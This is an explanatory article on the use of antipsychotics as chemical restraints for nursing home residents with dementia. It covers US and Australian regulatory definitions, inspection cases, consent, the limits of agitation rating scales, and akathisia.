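# Chemical restraint of agitated people with dementia as a precedent for sedating distress

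## Dementia, agitation and the drugs used to quiet it

For at least fifty years, nursing homes in the United States have given antipsychotic drugs to residents with dementia who shouted, hit, wandered or fought off the people trying to wash them. These drugs were developed in the 1950s for schizophrenia, and many of them also sedate. By the mid-1970s the Senate Special Committee on Aging cited "ample evidence" that homes tranquillised patients "to keep them quiet", according to Undark's *Nursing Homes Overuse ‘Chemical Restraints’ on Dementia Patients*. Patients had difficulty objecting because many could not understand what a pill was for, and some could no longer put a refusal into words. The drugs often quieted them but also raised their risk of death, and homes kept giving them after regulators had warned of that risk. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that about 17% of long-stay residents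 (those in a home for more than about 100 days) receive an antipsychotic.

### What dementia does to a person in pain

Dementia is a progressive loss of memory, thinking and everyday ability that occurs as nerve cells in the brain stop communicating normally and die. People with Alzheimer's disease, the most common form, lose memory first, whereas Lewy body dementia can begin with disturbed sleep and behaviour.

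A resident who has lost her recent memory may not know that she lives in a nursing home, or that the aide undressing her did the same yesterday. As her language declines, she loses the ability to ask. Damage to the frontal lobes, which people need to control impulses, makes her more likely to hit someone when she is alarmed. Cummings, Mintzer and colleagues (2014), in *Agitation in cognitive disorders*, cite clinical and brain-imaging studies that link agitation to poor frontal lobe function.

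Suppose her hip hurts. Somebody without dementia notices the pain, locates it, remembers that it was there yesterday and tells a nurse. Dementia can disrupt any of these steps. Ahn and Horgas (2013), in *The relationship between pain and disruptive behaviors*, describe how it impairs a person's ability to remember, interpret and respond to pain, so that residents report less pain than they have. The staff see a woman who screams when they turn her in bed and hits the aide who lifts her leg. The geriatric psychiatrist Helen Kales told Knowable Magazine about a man with a torn tendon in his shoulder whose daughter had found him increasingly "ornery" and "awful".

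*Testing the Implementation of the PAIN-CPG-EIT* (Resnick, Galik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30% to 80% of nursing home residents with dementia have pain. It is less clear how much of their agitation pain explains. Ahn and Horgas analysed routine assessments from 2009 of 56,577 Florida nursing home residents with dementia. With each step up a pain scale from 0 to 3, the odds of being in a higher category of agitation rose by 17%, while the odds for aggression rose by only 4%. The pattern was the same among the 17,435 residents who had taken no psychotropic drug in the past week, who made up less than a third of the total. But the full statistical models, which included pain, accounted for just 6% to 15% of the variation in behaviour, and data from a single point in time cannot establish cause. The pain ratings were also weakest for the residents for whom they mattered most, those who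 could not give a reliable answer, because staff rated their pain for them. Residents in more pain wandered less, presumably because walking hurt, so a resident who sits still may also be in pain.

A trial gives better evidence of cause. Husebo, Ballard and colleagues (2011), in *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances*, randomised 60 nursing home units in western Norway, with 352 residents who had moderate to severe dementia and marked behavioural disturbance. One group of units treated pain by a stepwise protocol and the other continued usual care. Pain treatment reduced agitation, according to the University of Bergen's *Pain, Psychosis and Agitation in People with Dementia*. The Mental Elf, a website that appraises health research, urged caution because the trial lacked proper blinding, and people who know which residents are getting painkillers may rate them as calmer.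 The trial also excluded residents whose main symptom was severe aggression, according to a later analysis of it, *The Interactive Relationship between Pain, Psychosis, and Agitation in People with Dementia*. The result supports looking for pain first, but it doesn't show that pain causes the most violent cases.

Unmet needs other than pain may also cause agitation. Cohen-Mansfield, Dakheel-Ali and colleagues, in *Which unmet needs contribute to behavior problems in persons with advanced dementia?*, assessed 89 residents of six Maryland nursing homes and found about three unmet needs per resident, including boredom. All 89 had behaviour problems, so we cannot tell from the count whether calmer residents had fewer needs or just complained of them less.

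### What counts as agitation

Researchers studied agitation for decades without agreeing on what it was. The International Psychogeriatric Association, a professional body for the mental health of older people, set up a working group to settle the matter, and Cummings and colleagues published its consensus criteria. A person has agitation, on this definition, when all of these hold:

- The person has dementia or another cognitive impairment.
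- The person shows excessive movement (pacing, rocking), verbal aggression (yelling, cursing) or physical aggression (grabbing, hitting, resisting), along with observed or inferred emotional distress. The behaviour is a change from how the person was before the illness, and it has lasted or kept recurring for at least two weeks.
- The behaviour causes disability, for instance in relationships or daily activities, beyond what the cognitive impairment would cause alone.
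- Another psychiatric illness, a medical illness, a drug or poor care does not fully account for it.

The group called these criteria provisional. The association has since dropped that word and changed little else.

Cummings and colleagues required distress because they did not want doctors to treat a patient whose behaviour upsets a relative or caregiver but not the patient. They accept that clinicians cannot observe an emotional state directly and must infer it from behaviour, such as irritability or emotional outbursts. A resident's shouting could therefore be enough to meet the distress requirement. The last criterion has a similar weakness. It excludes a woman who screams solely because she has broken her hip, but someone must find the fracture first.

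The definition also had commercial uses. Regulators can approve a drug only for a condition that has been described, and the group gave this as one of its reasons for writing the definition. Two drug companies, Otsuka and Avanir, helped pay for its expert meeting. None of this makes the criteria wrong, and they are stricter than the everyday use of "agitation" on a ward. More than half of the 557 people who answered the group's first survey, most of them physicians, would have counted constant "unwarranted" requests for attention or help as agitation.

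An older definition, in Cohen-Mansfield's (1991) *Instruction Manual for the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI)*, leaves out distress. It describes agitation as inappropriate speech, noise or movement that an outside observer does not judge to result directly from the person's needs or confusion. A shout therefore counts as agitation when the observer sees no such cause. It is simpler and safer to use "agitation" for the behaviour and "distress" for the feeling that may lie behind it.

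### How researchers score it

That manual is for the *Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI)*, a scale that many studies use. A carer rates how often each of 29 behaviours, such as hitting, kicking, biting and throwing things, occurred in the past two weeks, from 1 ("never") to 7 ("several times an hour"). Totals range from 29 to 203. Researchers usually treat a total above 45 as clinically significant, according to *Healthcare resource utilisation and costs of agitation in people with dementia*, a study of English care homes.

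The total reflects the frequency and variety of behaviours and gives every behaviour the same weight, which produces odd results. A resident who hits people several times an hour and does nothing else on the list scores 35, well under the cutoff, while one who does nine milder things once or twice a week scores 47 and is over it. A resident who sleeps through the whole fortnight gets the best possible score, 29.

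The other common scale is the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, which covers 12 kinds of symptom, including agitation, delusions, depression and apathy. The scorer multiplies frequency (up to 4) by severity (up to 3), and a product of 4 or more usually counts as significant. *Individual music therapy for managing neuropsychiatric symptoms for people with dementia* explains that in the nursing home version, researchers interview staff and separately record, from 0 to 5, how much each symptom disrupts the staff's work. Scoring disruption separately is sensible, because trouble for the staff is different from trouble for the resident. But both scales rely on what someone other than the person with dementia has noticed.

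Estimates of how common agitation is depend on the instrument used. Ahn and Horgas counted 24% of their Florida residents as agitated, using two items, restlessness and repetitive movement. In the English homes, 40% of 1,424 residents scored above 45 on the Cohen-Mansfield scale. Faherty, O' Mahony and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying instruments for measuring agitation and other non-cognitive symptoms*, give a range of 24% to 88% for European nursing homes and geriatric facilities. Severe or very frequent agitation is much less common. *Relationship between the severity of agitation and quality of life*, a study of German nursing homes, cites 6.3% for severe agitation in Germany and 7.4% for very frequent agitation in the Netherlands. Most residents counted as agitated in the higher estimates therefore have agitation that is neither severe nor constant.

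### How antipsychotics act

Antipsychotics work mainly by occupying the receptors for dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other, so that dopamine cannot bind to them. In schizophrenia, this can weaken delusions and hallucinations. But the brain circuits that start and smooth movement also depend on dopamine. Parkinson's disease kills the cells that supply it, and drugs that block its receptors can cause much the same slow, stiff movement, tremor and shuffling walk.

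Many antipsychotics also block receptors for histamine, which helps keep people awake when it acts in the brain. Older allergy tablets cause drowsiness for the same reason. A resident on one of these drugs may move less because the dopamine blockade has slowed her or because she is half asleep, even if her hip still hurts.

Doctors divide the drugs into older, "typical" ones, such as haloperidol, and newer, "atypical" ones, such as risperidone (sold as Risperdal), olanzapine (Zyprexa) and quetiapine (Seroquel). The older drugs readily cause involuntary movements and tics, and the newer ones do so less. The newer drugs are not necessarily less sedating, because olanzapine and quetiapine strongly block histamine receptors, which haloperidol barely affects. In some respects, the patient's age matters more than the type of drug. The neurologist Bruce Miller told Undark that a person with schizophrenia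 might tolerate 200 milligrams of a drug, while an older patient might manage only 5 before starting to fall.

The milder effect on movement helped to open a market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each drug for particular conditions, which are listed on its label. Prescribing a drug for an unlisted use, known as off-label prescribing, is lawful and ordinary, but the manufacturer may not promote the drug for that use. For decades every antipsychotic prescription for agitation in dementia was off-label, because the FDA had approved no drug for that purpose. In 2023 it approved the first, an antipsychotic called brexpiprazole, for agitation in Alzheimer's disease. Otsuka, which had helped to fund the meeting on the definition, is one of the companies that developed the drug.

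In 2009 Eli Lilly agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle charges that it had promoted Zyprexa, without approval, for residents with symptoms of dementia, Undark reports. That same year Omnicare, a pharmacy company that served nursing homes, settled a $98 million lawsuit over allegations that it had taken kickbacks for recommending Risperdal and other drugs.

### Who gives the drugs and who oversees them

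Nursing assistants do most of the washing, dressing and lifting in a nursing home, so they are the staff residents hit most often. Lori Smetanka of the advocacy group National Consumer Voice for Quality Long-Term Care told Knowable Magazine that one assistant may have well over a dozen residents on a day shift. Licensed nurses assess residents, hand out medicines and call the prescriber, usually a physician or nurse practitioner, who is often off site.

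Prescribers therefore depend heavily on what a nurse tells them. Jonathan Evans, a geriatrician in Virginia, described one such call to Undark. Earlier that day he had visited a woman with mild dementia and found her well. Staff later discovered her naked and alone in another resident's bedroom, and a nurse called to ask for an antipsychotic "to make her behave". Evans refused. The episode would fail two of the psychogeriatric association's criteria, because it happened only once and no distress was reported, but a more obliging or busier doctor could have agreed.

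Two federal agencies influence drug use in nursing homes, but their powers differ. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the public insurance programmes that pay for much nursing home care. Homes that want this money must follow CMS's rules, and state inspectors check that they do. CMS also publishes a star rating for each home, and in 2012 it began the National Partnership, a campaign to improve dementia care and reduce antipsychotic use. The FDA regulates drugs and their makers. It can require a warning on a drug's label, but it does not supervise the doctors who prescribe the drug or the homes that give it.

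On its web page for the *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care*, CMS claims to have "significantly reduced" the use of antipsychotics in residents with no clinical need for them. But according to Knowable Magazine, two 2026 reports by the health department's Office of Inspector General, which audits CMS's programmes, found homes still using the drugs as chemical restraints, often without first trying the non-drug approaches that the rules require. The office can recommend changes to the rules but cannot make them.

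## When a drug counts as a restraint

Federal rules forbid nursing homes from using chemical restraints but allow them to give antipsychotics. The same tablet can be used to treat or to restrain, so an inspector who finds a drowsy resident on risperidone has to work out which the home is doing.

### The federal definition

Two federal regulations, 42 CFR 483.10 and 483.12, provide the definition. A nursing home may not give a resident a drug as a restraint "for purposes of discipline or convenience" when the resident's medical symptoms do not call for it. CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025) contains the current instructions to inspectors for applying these words. They must consider the drug's purpose, the resident's medical symptoms and the alternatives to medication.

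The regulation names two improper purposes, discipline and convenience. Discipline means that staff act to punish or penalise a resident. In CMS's example, a resident pinches staff while resisting a bath, and they medicate him before the next bath without finding out why he resists. CMS defines convenience as giving an unnecessary drug that leaves a resident subdued or in need of less effort from staff, whether or not anyone intended that.

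The CMS guidance goes further than the regulation's phrase "for purposes of". Guidance cannot override a regulation, so a home could argue that it did not restrain a resident whom it sedated by accident. But the text gives CMS some support, because the opening of 483.12 lists any restraint "not required to treat the resident's medical symptoms" alongside corporal punishment, without mentioning purpose.

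CMS defines a medical symptom as any "indication or characteristic of a medical, physical, or psychological condition". Almost anything that dementia makes a person do would qualify, so whether a drug counts as a restraint depends largely on whether it is "required" to treat the symptom. CMS tells inspectors that a diagnosis alone does not necessarily justify a psychotropic drug (one that affects mental processes and behaviour, such as an antipsychotic). Such a drug may be justified if the resident's behaviour is dangerous or she is in significant distress, but only while the symptom persists. If staff continue the drug after the symptom has gone, and it sedates the resident or makes her easier to look after, it has become a chemical restraint.

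Staff must also try non-drug approaches first, unless these are medically unsuitable for the resident. CMS reasons that a drug was not required if a safer alternative should have come first. This holds even for a drug that the FDA has approved for the symptom, such as brexpiprazole, approved in 2023. Staff should first rule out causes such as pain, infection, hunger, noise, an unfamiliar carer, loneliness or a mistaken belief about where the resident lives. If the medical record does not show that they did, inspectors are to treat the drug as unnecessary and cite the home.

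A woman with a painful hip screams when staff turn her in bed. If a doctor prescribes quetiapine before anyone has examined the hip, and she then lies quietly, the drug meets CMS's definition of a chemical restraint, even if the nurse who asked for it wanted to help her.

### Treatment, emergencies and unnecessary drugs

Suppose instead that a resident is terrified every evening because she believes strangers are in her room. Staff have checked for infection, changed the lighting and sat with her, but she is still terrified. A low dose of an antipsychotic, with a date for trying to reduce it, would count as treatment under the federal rules. The American Psychiatric Association's guideline allows such use only when symptoms are severe, dangerous or significantly distressing to the patient. Whether the drug would make her less frightened is a separate medical question.

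Emergency tranquillisation is harder to classify because its purpose is to sedate. A man with delirium (sudden, severe confusion, often from an infection) who is swinging a chair at his roommate may need a fast-acting drug before anyone can try anything else. CMS accepts that drugs must occasionally come first, but the home must still look for other approaches afterwards. An order to give a psychotropic drug "as needed" lasts only 14 days. To write a new one for an antipsychotic, the prescriber must examine the resident in person, so a doctor could not lawfully renew the order based on a staff report or a phone call like the one Jonathan Evans received. CMS also gives inspectors an example that it classes as actual harm, in which a resident's delirium subsides but nobody stops the emergency drug, and she misses group activities because she is drowsy.

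An "unnecessary drug" is a wider category than a restraint, because the drug need not quieten anyone. Under 42 CFR 483.45, a drug is unnecessary if the dose is excessive, it goes on too long, nobody monitors it adequately, there is no adequate reason for it, or its ill effects mean the dose should be reduced. A resident whose symptoms have improved on a psychotropic drug, and who shows no ill effects, may still be on it unlawfully if nobody has tried a lower dose or explained why not.

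Since April 2025, CMS has had inspectors cite both chemical restraints and unnecessary psychotropic drugs under one numbered tag, F605. LeadingAge New York, an association of care providers, called this a significant change because F605 is an abuse tag. Because the tag now covers both violations, a count of F605 citations no longer shows how many homes restrained residents and how many only failed to review a dose.

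### Australia's definition

The Australian definition looks similar. The Australian Government's *Quality of Care Amendment (Minimising the Use of Restraints) Principles 2019* (2019) defined chemical restraint as the use of medication "for the purpose of influencing a person's behaviour". The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Overview of restrictive practices* (2026) now specifies that this must be the "primary purpose". It excludes medicine prescribed for a diagnosed mental disorder, a physical illness or a physical condition, or for end-of-life care.

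Classifying a drug as a chemical restraint has different consequences in the two countries. In the United States a chemical restraint is improper by definition, so no home may use one. In Australia it is one of several "restrictive practices" that a home may use as a last resort, in the least restrictive form, for the shortest time and with consent, according to the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Provider resources*. An American home that wants to give a sedating drug therefore has to maintain that the drug is treatment, while an Australian home can admit that it is restraining someone and still be within the law if it meets those conditions.

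Consider a man with dementia who repeatedly punches other residents. Staff treat his pain, move him to a quieter room and change who washes him, and he goes on punching. His doctor records all this, prescribes a little risperidone, watches for side effects and plans to reduce the dose. By CMS's rules this is treatment, because the behaviour is dangerous and the alternatives have failed. By the Australian definition it is probably chemical restraint. The doctor's main aim is to stop the punching, and risperidone does nothing for the disease that is damaging the man's brain. (A home might reply that the punching is part of a physical illness, which is why "probably" is needed.)

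A drug can also count as a restraint under the CMS definition but not the Australian one. For example, a woman starts taking a sedating antihistamine for a rash. The rash clears, but nobody stops the tablets, and she dozes through her days. CMS would call that a chemical restraint, since the symptom has gone and the drug subdues her. It falls outside the Australian definition because nobody was trying to influence her behaviour.

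Australian law also takes some account of effects. The Australian Government's *Replacement Explanatory Statement* (2021) describes restrictive practices, the broader category that includes chemical restraint, as anything that has the effect of restricting a person's rights or freedom of movement. Primary Health Tasmania's *Aged care reform update* (2026) accordingly advises providers to consider what a practice does to the person as well as the reason for it.

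### Four cases

Real cases are messier than these. In March 2026, the Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) published a collection of them in *Nursing Homes' Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents*, a review of 40 inspection reports that CMS completed between 2018 and 2021. Inspectors had observed residents, read records and interviewed staff, residents and families.

The 40 inspection reports are not a representative sample. HHS OIG asked CMS for every report from two kinds of special inspection, one focused on dementia care and the other on schizophrenia diagnoses, and received 78. It selected 40 using criteria that included how recent the inspection was and whether inspectors had cited the home for misusing antipsychotics, so the sample overrepresents these citations. HHS OIG did not independently check what the inspectors wrote or estimate how common the practices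 are.

The review can still show how a home comes to drug a resident without good reason, and how the doctors and pharmacists who should prevent it fail to. CMS replied that its own inspectors had found these cases, so the inspections worked, and that it had already dealt with them. That is a fair point about those homes, but the programme includes about 15,000 nursing homes, and the 78 inspections can have reached only a tiny fraction of them.

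One of the clearest cases comes from a home in Virginia. According to her family, a woman with dementia got upset and made noise at night when staff took a long time to answer her call light. The home said it gave her an antipsychotic because she yelled at night. Inspectors cited the home for using a chemical restraint, and the case easily meets the conditions for one. Staff could have prevented the yelling by answering the light sooner, so the drug was not required, and a quieter resident meant less work for them at night.

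The same home gave an antipsychotic to a man who wanted to stay in bed. Staff regularly forced him into his wheelchair, he tried to get back into bed, and the home used the drug to "calm him down". It admitted that this was a chemical restraint. Staff may have had a decent motive for getting him up, since people who lie in bed all day lose strength and develop pressure sores. But wanting to go back to bed is not in itself a symptom, and an antipsychotic does not treat weakness or pressure sores.

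A woman more than a hundred years old in a Pennsylvania home carried baby dolls and talked happily about her "babies". Caring for them comforted her. The home gave her an antipsychotic for this, although its own psychiatrist acknowledged that holding a doll was not a delusion that would justify one. The case fits the federal definition of a restraint less well than the two from Virginia, and HHS OIG does not call it one. A woman sitting contentedly with a doll makes little work for staff, and the published account does not mention whether the drug made her drowsy. If it did, the case meets CMS's test, because the drug subdued her and treated no symptom. Otherwise, the drug was unnecessary but may not have been a restraint. It would more clearly be a restraint under the Australian definition, because the home prescribed it to change her behavior.

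In Louisiana, a physician defensibly prescribed an 88-year-old resident an extra bedtime dose of an antipsychotic, to be given only if needed. Several nurses acknowledged giving it nearly every night without assessing the resident's behaviour, and one explained that they wanted to "keep it smooth sailing". The records showed no disruptive behaviour. HHS OIG describes this as a drug given without a clinical rationale and does not call it a restraint, but the facts come close to the definition. The nurse's stated reason was convenience, and there was no symptom to treat. The only missing element is the drug's effect on the resident, which the account does not describe. In a similar example from CMS's instructions, staff give an as-needed psychotropic every night to help a resident sleep, until the resident sleeps through breakfast and loses weight.

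The Louisiana case also shows that a drug given under a lawful order can still count as a restraint. Inspectors have to look at who gave each dose and why, as well as what the doctor wrote.

### Mixed motives and convenient diagnoses

Critics of a test based on purpose can object that people seldom have only one purpose. A nurse who asks for an antipsychotic at night may want to relieve a patient's fear and also want some quiet, and she may not know which mattered more. Critics can also object that if the law exempts treatment, a doctor can avoid the rules on restraint by recording a condition for the drug to treat.

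The first half of this objection is weaker against the American rule than it may seem. Under that rule, a drug is a restraint only if it is used for discipline or convenience and is not required to treat the resident's symptoms. If the woman's terror requires the drug, it is not a restraint, even if the nurse also wants peace. If her terror doesn't require it, the drug can still be a restraint when the nurse gives it out of sympathy, because CMS also counts unintended convenience. The objection is stronger against the Australian test, because someone must decide which of the nurse's purposes was primary.

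Both definitions exempt treatment, and both rely on a clinician to record the condition being treated. Some American nursing homes recorded false diagnoses of schizophrenia, which made antipsychotics look like standard care. In response, CMS told inspectors to look for evidence that the resident meets the psychiatric criteria for the diagnosis. If a practitioner repeatedly prescribes antipsychotics for new diagnoses without such evidence, for instance in three or more cases, inspectors are told to discuss referring them to the state medical or nursing board.

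CMS comes close to defining restraint without reference to purpose in its guidance for hospital inspectors. Under *A 0160*, a drug is a restraint if it restricts the patient's freedom of movement and is not standard treatment for the patient's condition. A companion passage, *A 0159*, defines a treatment as standard if it stays within the uses and doses that the FDA has approved, follows national practice standards, and suits the particular patient. This removes some of the guesswork about motives. But most antipsychotic prescriptions for agitation in dementia are off-label, so on a literal reading they would fail, even those that the psychiatrists' guideline allows. The test also depends on an honest diagnosis, because antipsychotics are approved for schizophrenia and a false diagnosis of it would help a prescription pass the first criterion.

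The better reply to the critics is that inspectors can infer purpose from evidence, as courts do. They can compare the date of the first dose with staff notes on the resident from the preceding weeks, and look for any attempt to find a cause or try something else. They can also check whether doses cluster before baths or at bedtime, and whether the drug continued after the problem had gone. In one home that HHS OIG describes, a doctor raised a man's dose because the man seemed a little more agitated. He turned out to have pneumonia. He came back from hospital much improved, even singing, but nobody reconsidered the higher dose. His agitation no longer explained why he was taking it, whatever the doctor had first intended.

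CMS's *Unnecessary Medications, Chemical Restraints/Psychotropic Medications, and Medication Regimen Review Critical Element Pathway* (2025), the checklist inspectors use, follows this approach. Inspectors ask when the home last tried to reduce the dose, what happened, and, if it never tried, whether anyone gave a clinical reason. The home has to produce the justification, and a missing one is itself a violation, so inspectors don't have to prove what a nurse intended.

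Inferring motive from records works well against careless homes but less well against homes that keep good paperwork, because the people whose motives are in doubt also write the records. HHS OIG reports that a nurse practitioner repeatedly refused to reduce a resident's dose and attributed the decisions to a psychiatrist, though the resident had never seen one. That entry could be checked, but one such as "redirection attempted, not effective" is much harder to disprove a month later. In the four cases above, much of the telling evidence came from conversation: a psychiatrist conceded the point about the dolls, a nurse explained the extra doses, the Virginia home admitted restraining the man, and a family described the unanswered light. Staff who have learned what to avoid saying will be harder to catch. So inference from records only partly answers the objection, and it needs inspectors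 who have time to talk to people and to watch whether a resident is awake.

### Who can consent

Many residents who receive these drugs cannot decide for themselves whether to take them. Capacity, in medicine and law, is the ability to understand the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a choice. A diagnosis of dementia does not automatically mean that a person lacks capacity. A resident may have the capacity to refuse a bath but not to weigh a drug's calming effect against a higher risk of death.

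Before a home starts a psychotropic drug or raises the dose, CMS requires it to inform "the resident, family, and/or resident representative" of the benefits, the risks and the alternatives. For an antipsychotic, this includes the FDA's boxed warning (its most serious kind) about deaths among elderly people with dementia. The resident has the right to refuse. The record must show that the resident or representative was told this in advance and was able to choose. CMS accepts a signed form or other documentation as proof.

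CMS's phrase is imprecise about who decides. The son who visits every day may have no legal authority, while a daughter three states away holds the power of attorney. State law determines which of them can consent when their mother cannot. That person should choose as she would have chosen, as far as anyone knows, and otherwise in her interests, without considering whether the drug would make the night shift easier for staff.

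The representative also needs an honest account of the problem. Suppose a nurse phones a daughter to say that her mother yells all night and the doctor would like to try something to settle her. The daughter will probably agree. If the nurse adds that the yelling starts when nobody answers the call light, the daughter may ask for someone to answer it. Without that detail, she has not heard the most obvious alternative, and her agreement means very little even if she signs a form.

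The US federal definition of chemical restraint has no exception for consent, so a drug that sedates a resident for the staff's convenience is still a restraint, and a violation, even if the whole family has signed a consent form. In Australia, valid consent helps to make a restraint lawful. The Australian Department of Health's *Restrictive practices in aged care* explains that this consent must come from the older person or, if that person lacks capacity, from a "restrictive practices substitute decision-maker". Each state and territory has its own law on who that is.

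The Victorian Department of Health's *Restrictive practices and informed consent in aged care* says that restrictive practices are not medical treatment, so someone the resident has appointed to make medical decisions cannot consent to one without a second appointment under a separate 2024 Act. A daughter in Melbourne might therefore be able to approve her mother's heart surgery but not a sedating tablet. QUT's *Restrictive Practices* (2025), a law factsheet from an Australian university, says the only exception to consent is an emergency. Even with consent, the home must keep reviewing the restraint and consider reducing or stopping it.

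## The difference between distress and its visible signs

Agitation and distress often occur together, so a resident's shouting is worth investigating. But residents can also suffer quietly, or pace and shout without suffering, and a sedating drug can reduce agitation without relieving distress.

### Four combinations

| | Agitation visible | No agitation visible |
|---|---|---|
| Distress present | A woman with a painful hip screams when staff turn her in bed. | A lonely, frightened widower lies facing the wall and gives nobody any trouble. |
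| Distress absent | A retired caretaker hums as he tries every door on the corridor each evening. | A woman dozes in the sun after a good lunch. |

The caretaker would score points on the Cohen-Mansfield inventory for trying to get into places where he shouldn't be. By the psychogeriatric association's criteria he would not have agitation, because he shows no distress. A drug could stop him, but it would not relieve any distress. According to Cohen-Mansfield's manual, staff need to accommodate some agitated behaviours instead of discouraging them. The home could lock the doors to places he shouldn't enter and let him do his rounds.

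The widower would score close to zero, and from the doorway he looks much like the woman in the sun. HHS OIG describes a real resident whose feelings are just as hard to judge. Staff at a New York home called him "never aggressive". He was quiet, stayed in his room and disturbed nobody. The home gave him antipsychotics anyway and could not explain why. He may have been content or miserable, or the drug may have made him quiet.

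If quetiapine makes the woman with the painful hip sleep, her distress continues but is no longer visible. A painkiller that worked would have ended both the distress and the screaming. Staff who look in from the corridor would see a quiet woman in either case.

Someone who is deeply unconscious presumably feels nothing, so heavy enough sedation would remove distress for as long as it lasted. But a resident on an antipsychotic is more often drowsy than unconscious, and staff still have to turn, wash and feed her. A sore hip can hurt each time they move her. A sleepy resident may also be less able to signal pain or a new illness, according to Knowable Magazine.

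The magazine describes Bobby Tweed, a 78-year-old who grew listless after moving into a Tennessee nursing home. Staff labelled him "agitated" after a scuffle with another resident, but he had a urinary tract infection, which doctors treated. According to a wrongful death lawsuit, staff also gave him psychotropic drugs without his family's knowledge, and relatives who visited at different times of day could not wake him. If the family's account is right, Tweed could not have told anyone whether he was still in pain.

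### A score that falls because she sleeps

This kind of change can count as an improvement on the agitation inventory. Suppose an aide rates the woman with the painful hip for the two weeks before she starts quetiapine, and again after two weeks on the drug, with her hip still untreated. The numbers below are invented but use the inventory's scale, on which 1 means never, 3 once or twice a week, 5 once or twice a day and 6 several times a day.

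| Behaviour | Before the drug | On the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Screaming | 6 | 3 |
| Moaning (scored as "making strange noises") | 6 | 5 |
| Hitting | 5 | 2 |
| Grabbing | 5 | 1 |
| Pushing | 4 | 1 |
| Complaining | 4 | 1 |
| The other 23 behaviours, at 1 each | 23 | 23 |
| Total | 53 | 36 |

Her total drops by 17 points, from above the usual cutoff of 45 to well below it. She sleeps most of the day, so she has less time to scream, and when staff turn her she moans and falls back asleep. If paracetamol had relieved most of her pain, the aide might have recorded the same numbers.

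Cohen-Mansfield advises against adding up a total, because the behaviours differ too much in kind. Under the manual's thresholds, a resident is instead counted as agitated if, for example, she hits someone several times a week or screams at least once a day. The woman meets these thresholds before the drug but not afterwards. She still moans every day, but moaning is not on the manual's list of verbally agitated behaviours in nursing homes.

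Some versions of the inventory use code 8, "would occur if not prevented", for behaviour that something has suppressed. The manual's examples are physical, such as a restraint that stops a resident pacing. A rater could stretch the code to include behaviour suppressed by a drug, but the manual limits it to behaviours that have not occurred at all in the past two weeks. It might therefore apply to the woman's grabbing but not to her screaming.

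The inventory counts behaviours, as it was designed to. Raters following the manual do not judge whether a behaviour has an explanation, which helps keep their scores consistent. It is a mistake to read a lower score as relief, and a higher score can mislead too. One use given in the manual is to decide whether an elderly woman became more agitated after coming off a psychotropic drug. If the woman with the painful hip stopped quetiapine and her score rose back to 53, her doctor might conclude that she needed the drug, when she was in pain and no longer sedated.

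### Akathisia

Antipsychotics can also cause the behaviour that staff want them to stop. One side effect, akathisia, makes a person feel restless inside and urgently need to move. *Drug-Drug-Induced Akathisia* separates what the patient feels, such as tension, panic and irritability, from what others can see, such as pacing and crossing and uncrossing the legs. According to *Overview of Movement Disorders Secondary to Drugs*, patients with severe akathisia report losing control over their bodies, and some patients describe a localised form as pain.

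*How to manage antipsychotic-induced akathisia* (Moura, Esteves-Sousa and colleagues, 2021) reports that all antipsychotics can cause akathisia. *Differentiating tardive dyskinesia* estimates that it affects 20% to 35% of patients on drugs that block dopamine receptors. Half of cases begin within a month, and 90% within three months. Old age and cognitive impairment raise the risk, though the 20% to 35% estimate is not specific to people with dementia.

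Doctors depend heavily on the patient's account to diagnose akathisia, and even patients without dementia find it hard to describe. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to describe it at all. Staff see a woman get up, pace, sit down and get up again, and they score her for pacing and general restlessness on the inventory. If they report that her agitation is worse and the doctor raises the dose, she will probably feel worse. *Aripiprazole- and Lurasidone-Induced Akathisia*, a case report from outside dementia care, warns that doctors can make the same error when they mistake akathisia for anxiety.

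Doctors usually treat restlessness caused by a drug by lowering the dose or changing the drug. Moura and colleagues suggest quetiapine or olanzapine as the replacement. Both are strongly sedating, so a resident who stops pacing after the switch may no longer feel restless, or may just be too sedated to pace. Timing is a better clue to the cause. If a woman who used to sit comfortably becomes restless within days or weeks of a first dose or an increase, her doctor should suspect the drug before the dementia.

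### Two accounts of what agitation expresses

The unmet-needs model, which Cohen-Mansfield developed, gives a reason to expect distress behind much agitation. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. People with dementia still have ordinary needs, such as company, something to do and freedom from pain.
2. Dementia makes them less able to meet those needs themselves or to tell anyone about them.
3. Carers often don't notice the need, or don't feel able to meet it.
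4. The need therefore persists. The person may try to satisfy it, try to signal it, or simply react to going without.
5. If somebody finds the need and meets it, the behaviour should lessen.

Few people dispute that a person with dementia can be lonely or in pain, or that unmet needs and behaviour are correlated. *Needs in Nursing Homes and Their Relation with Cognitive and Functional Decline* found more behavioural and psychological symptoms in residents with more unmet needs, though more advanced disease could cause both. The main question is whether meeting the need reduces the behaviour, which trials can test.

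Cohen-Mansfield's definition of agitation seems to contradict this model, because it excludes behaviour that an observer judges to result directly from a need. Her review *Nonpharmacologic Interventions for Inappropriate Behaviors in Dementia* explains that the two are compatible because observers often cannot see the need. On this view, agitation is behaviour whose cause no observer has identified. If an X-ray shows that a woman is screaming because of a hip injury, her screaming may no longer count as agitation, even if it is just as loud.

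The review describes two rivals to the unmet-needs model. In the learning model, a resident learns to scream because staff come when she screams and leave her alone when she is quiet. In the stress-threshold model, dementia makes ordinary noise and activity overwhelming. Under all three models, the Virginia home should have answered the woman's call light sooner. The models imply different responses when a resident yells and nobody can find a reason. Staff following the learning model would give her attention while she is quiet, those following the stress-threshold model might turn off the television, and those following the unmet-needs model would keep looking for a reason.

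Tom Kitwood, a British psychologist, began instead with how other people treat a person with dementia. The argument of his 1997 book *Dementia Reconsidered* can be put in four steps:

1. Someone with dementia is still a person. Personhood is a standing that people give one another through recognition, respect and trust.
2. How she fares depends on the disease in her brain, but also on her health, her personality, her life history and the people around her.
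3. Ordinary care can wear her down. Staff talk over her, hurry her, trick her into complying or handle her like an object, mostly without malice. Kitwood called this "malignant social psychology".
4. Some of the distress and decline that people blame on the disease therefore comes from the care, and better care could reduce it.

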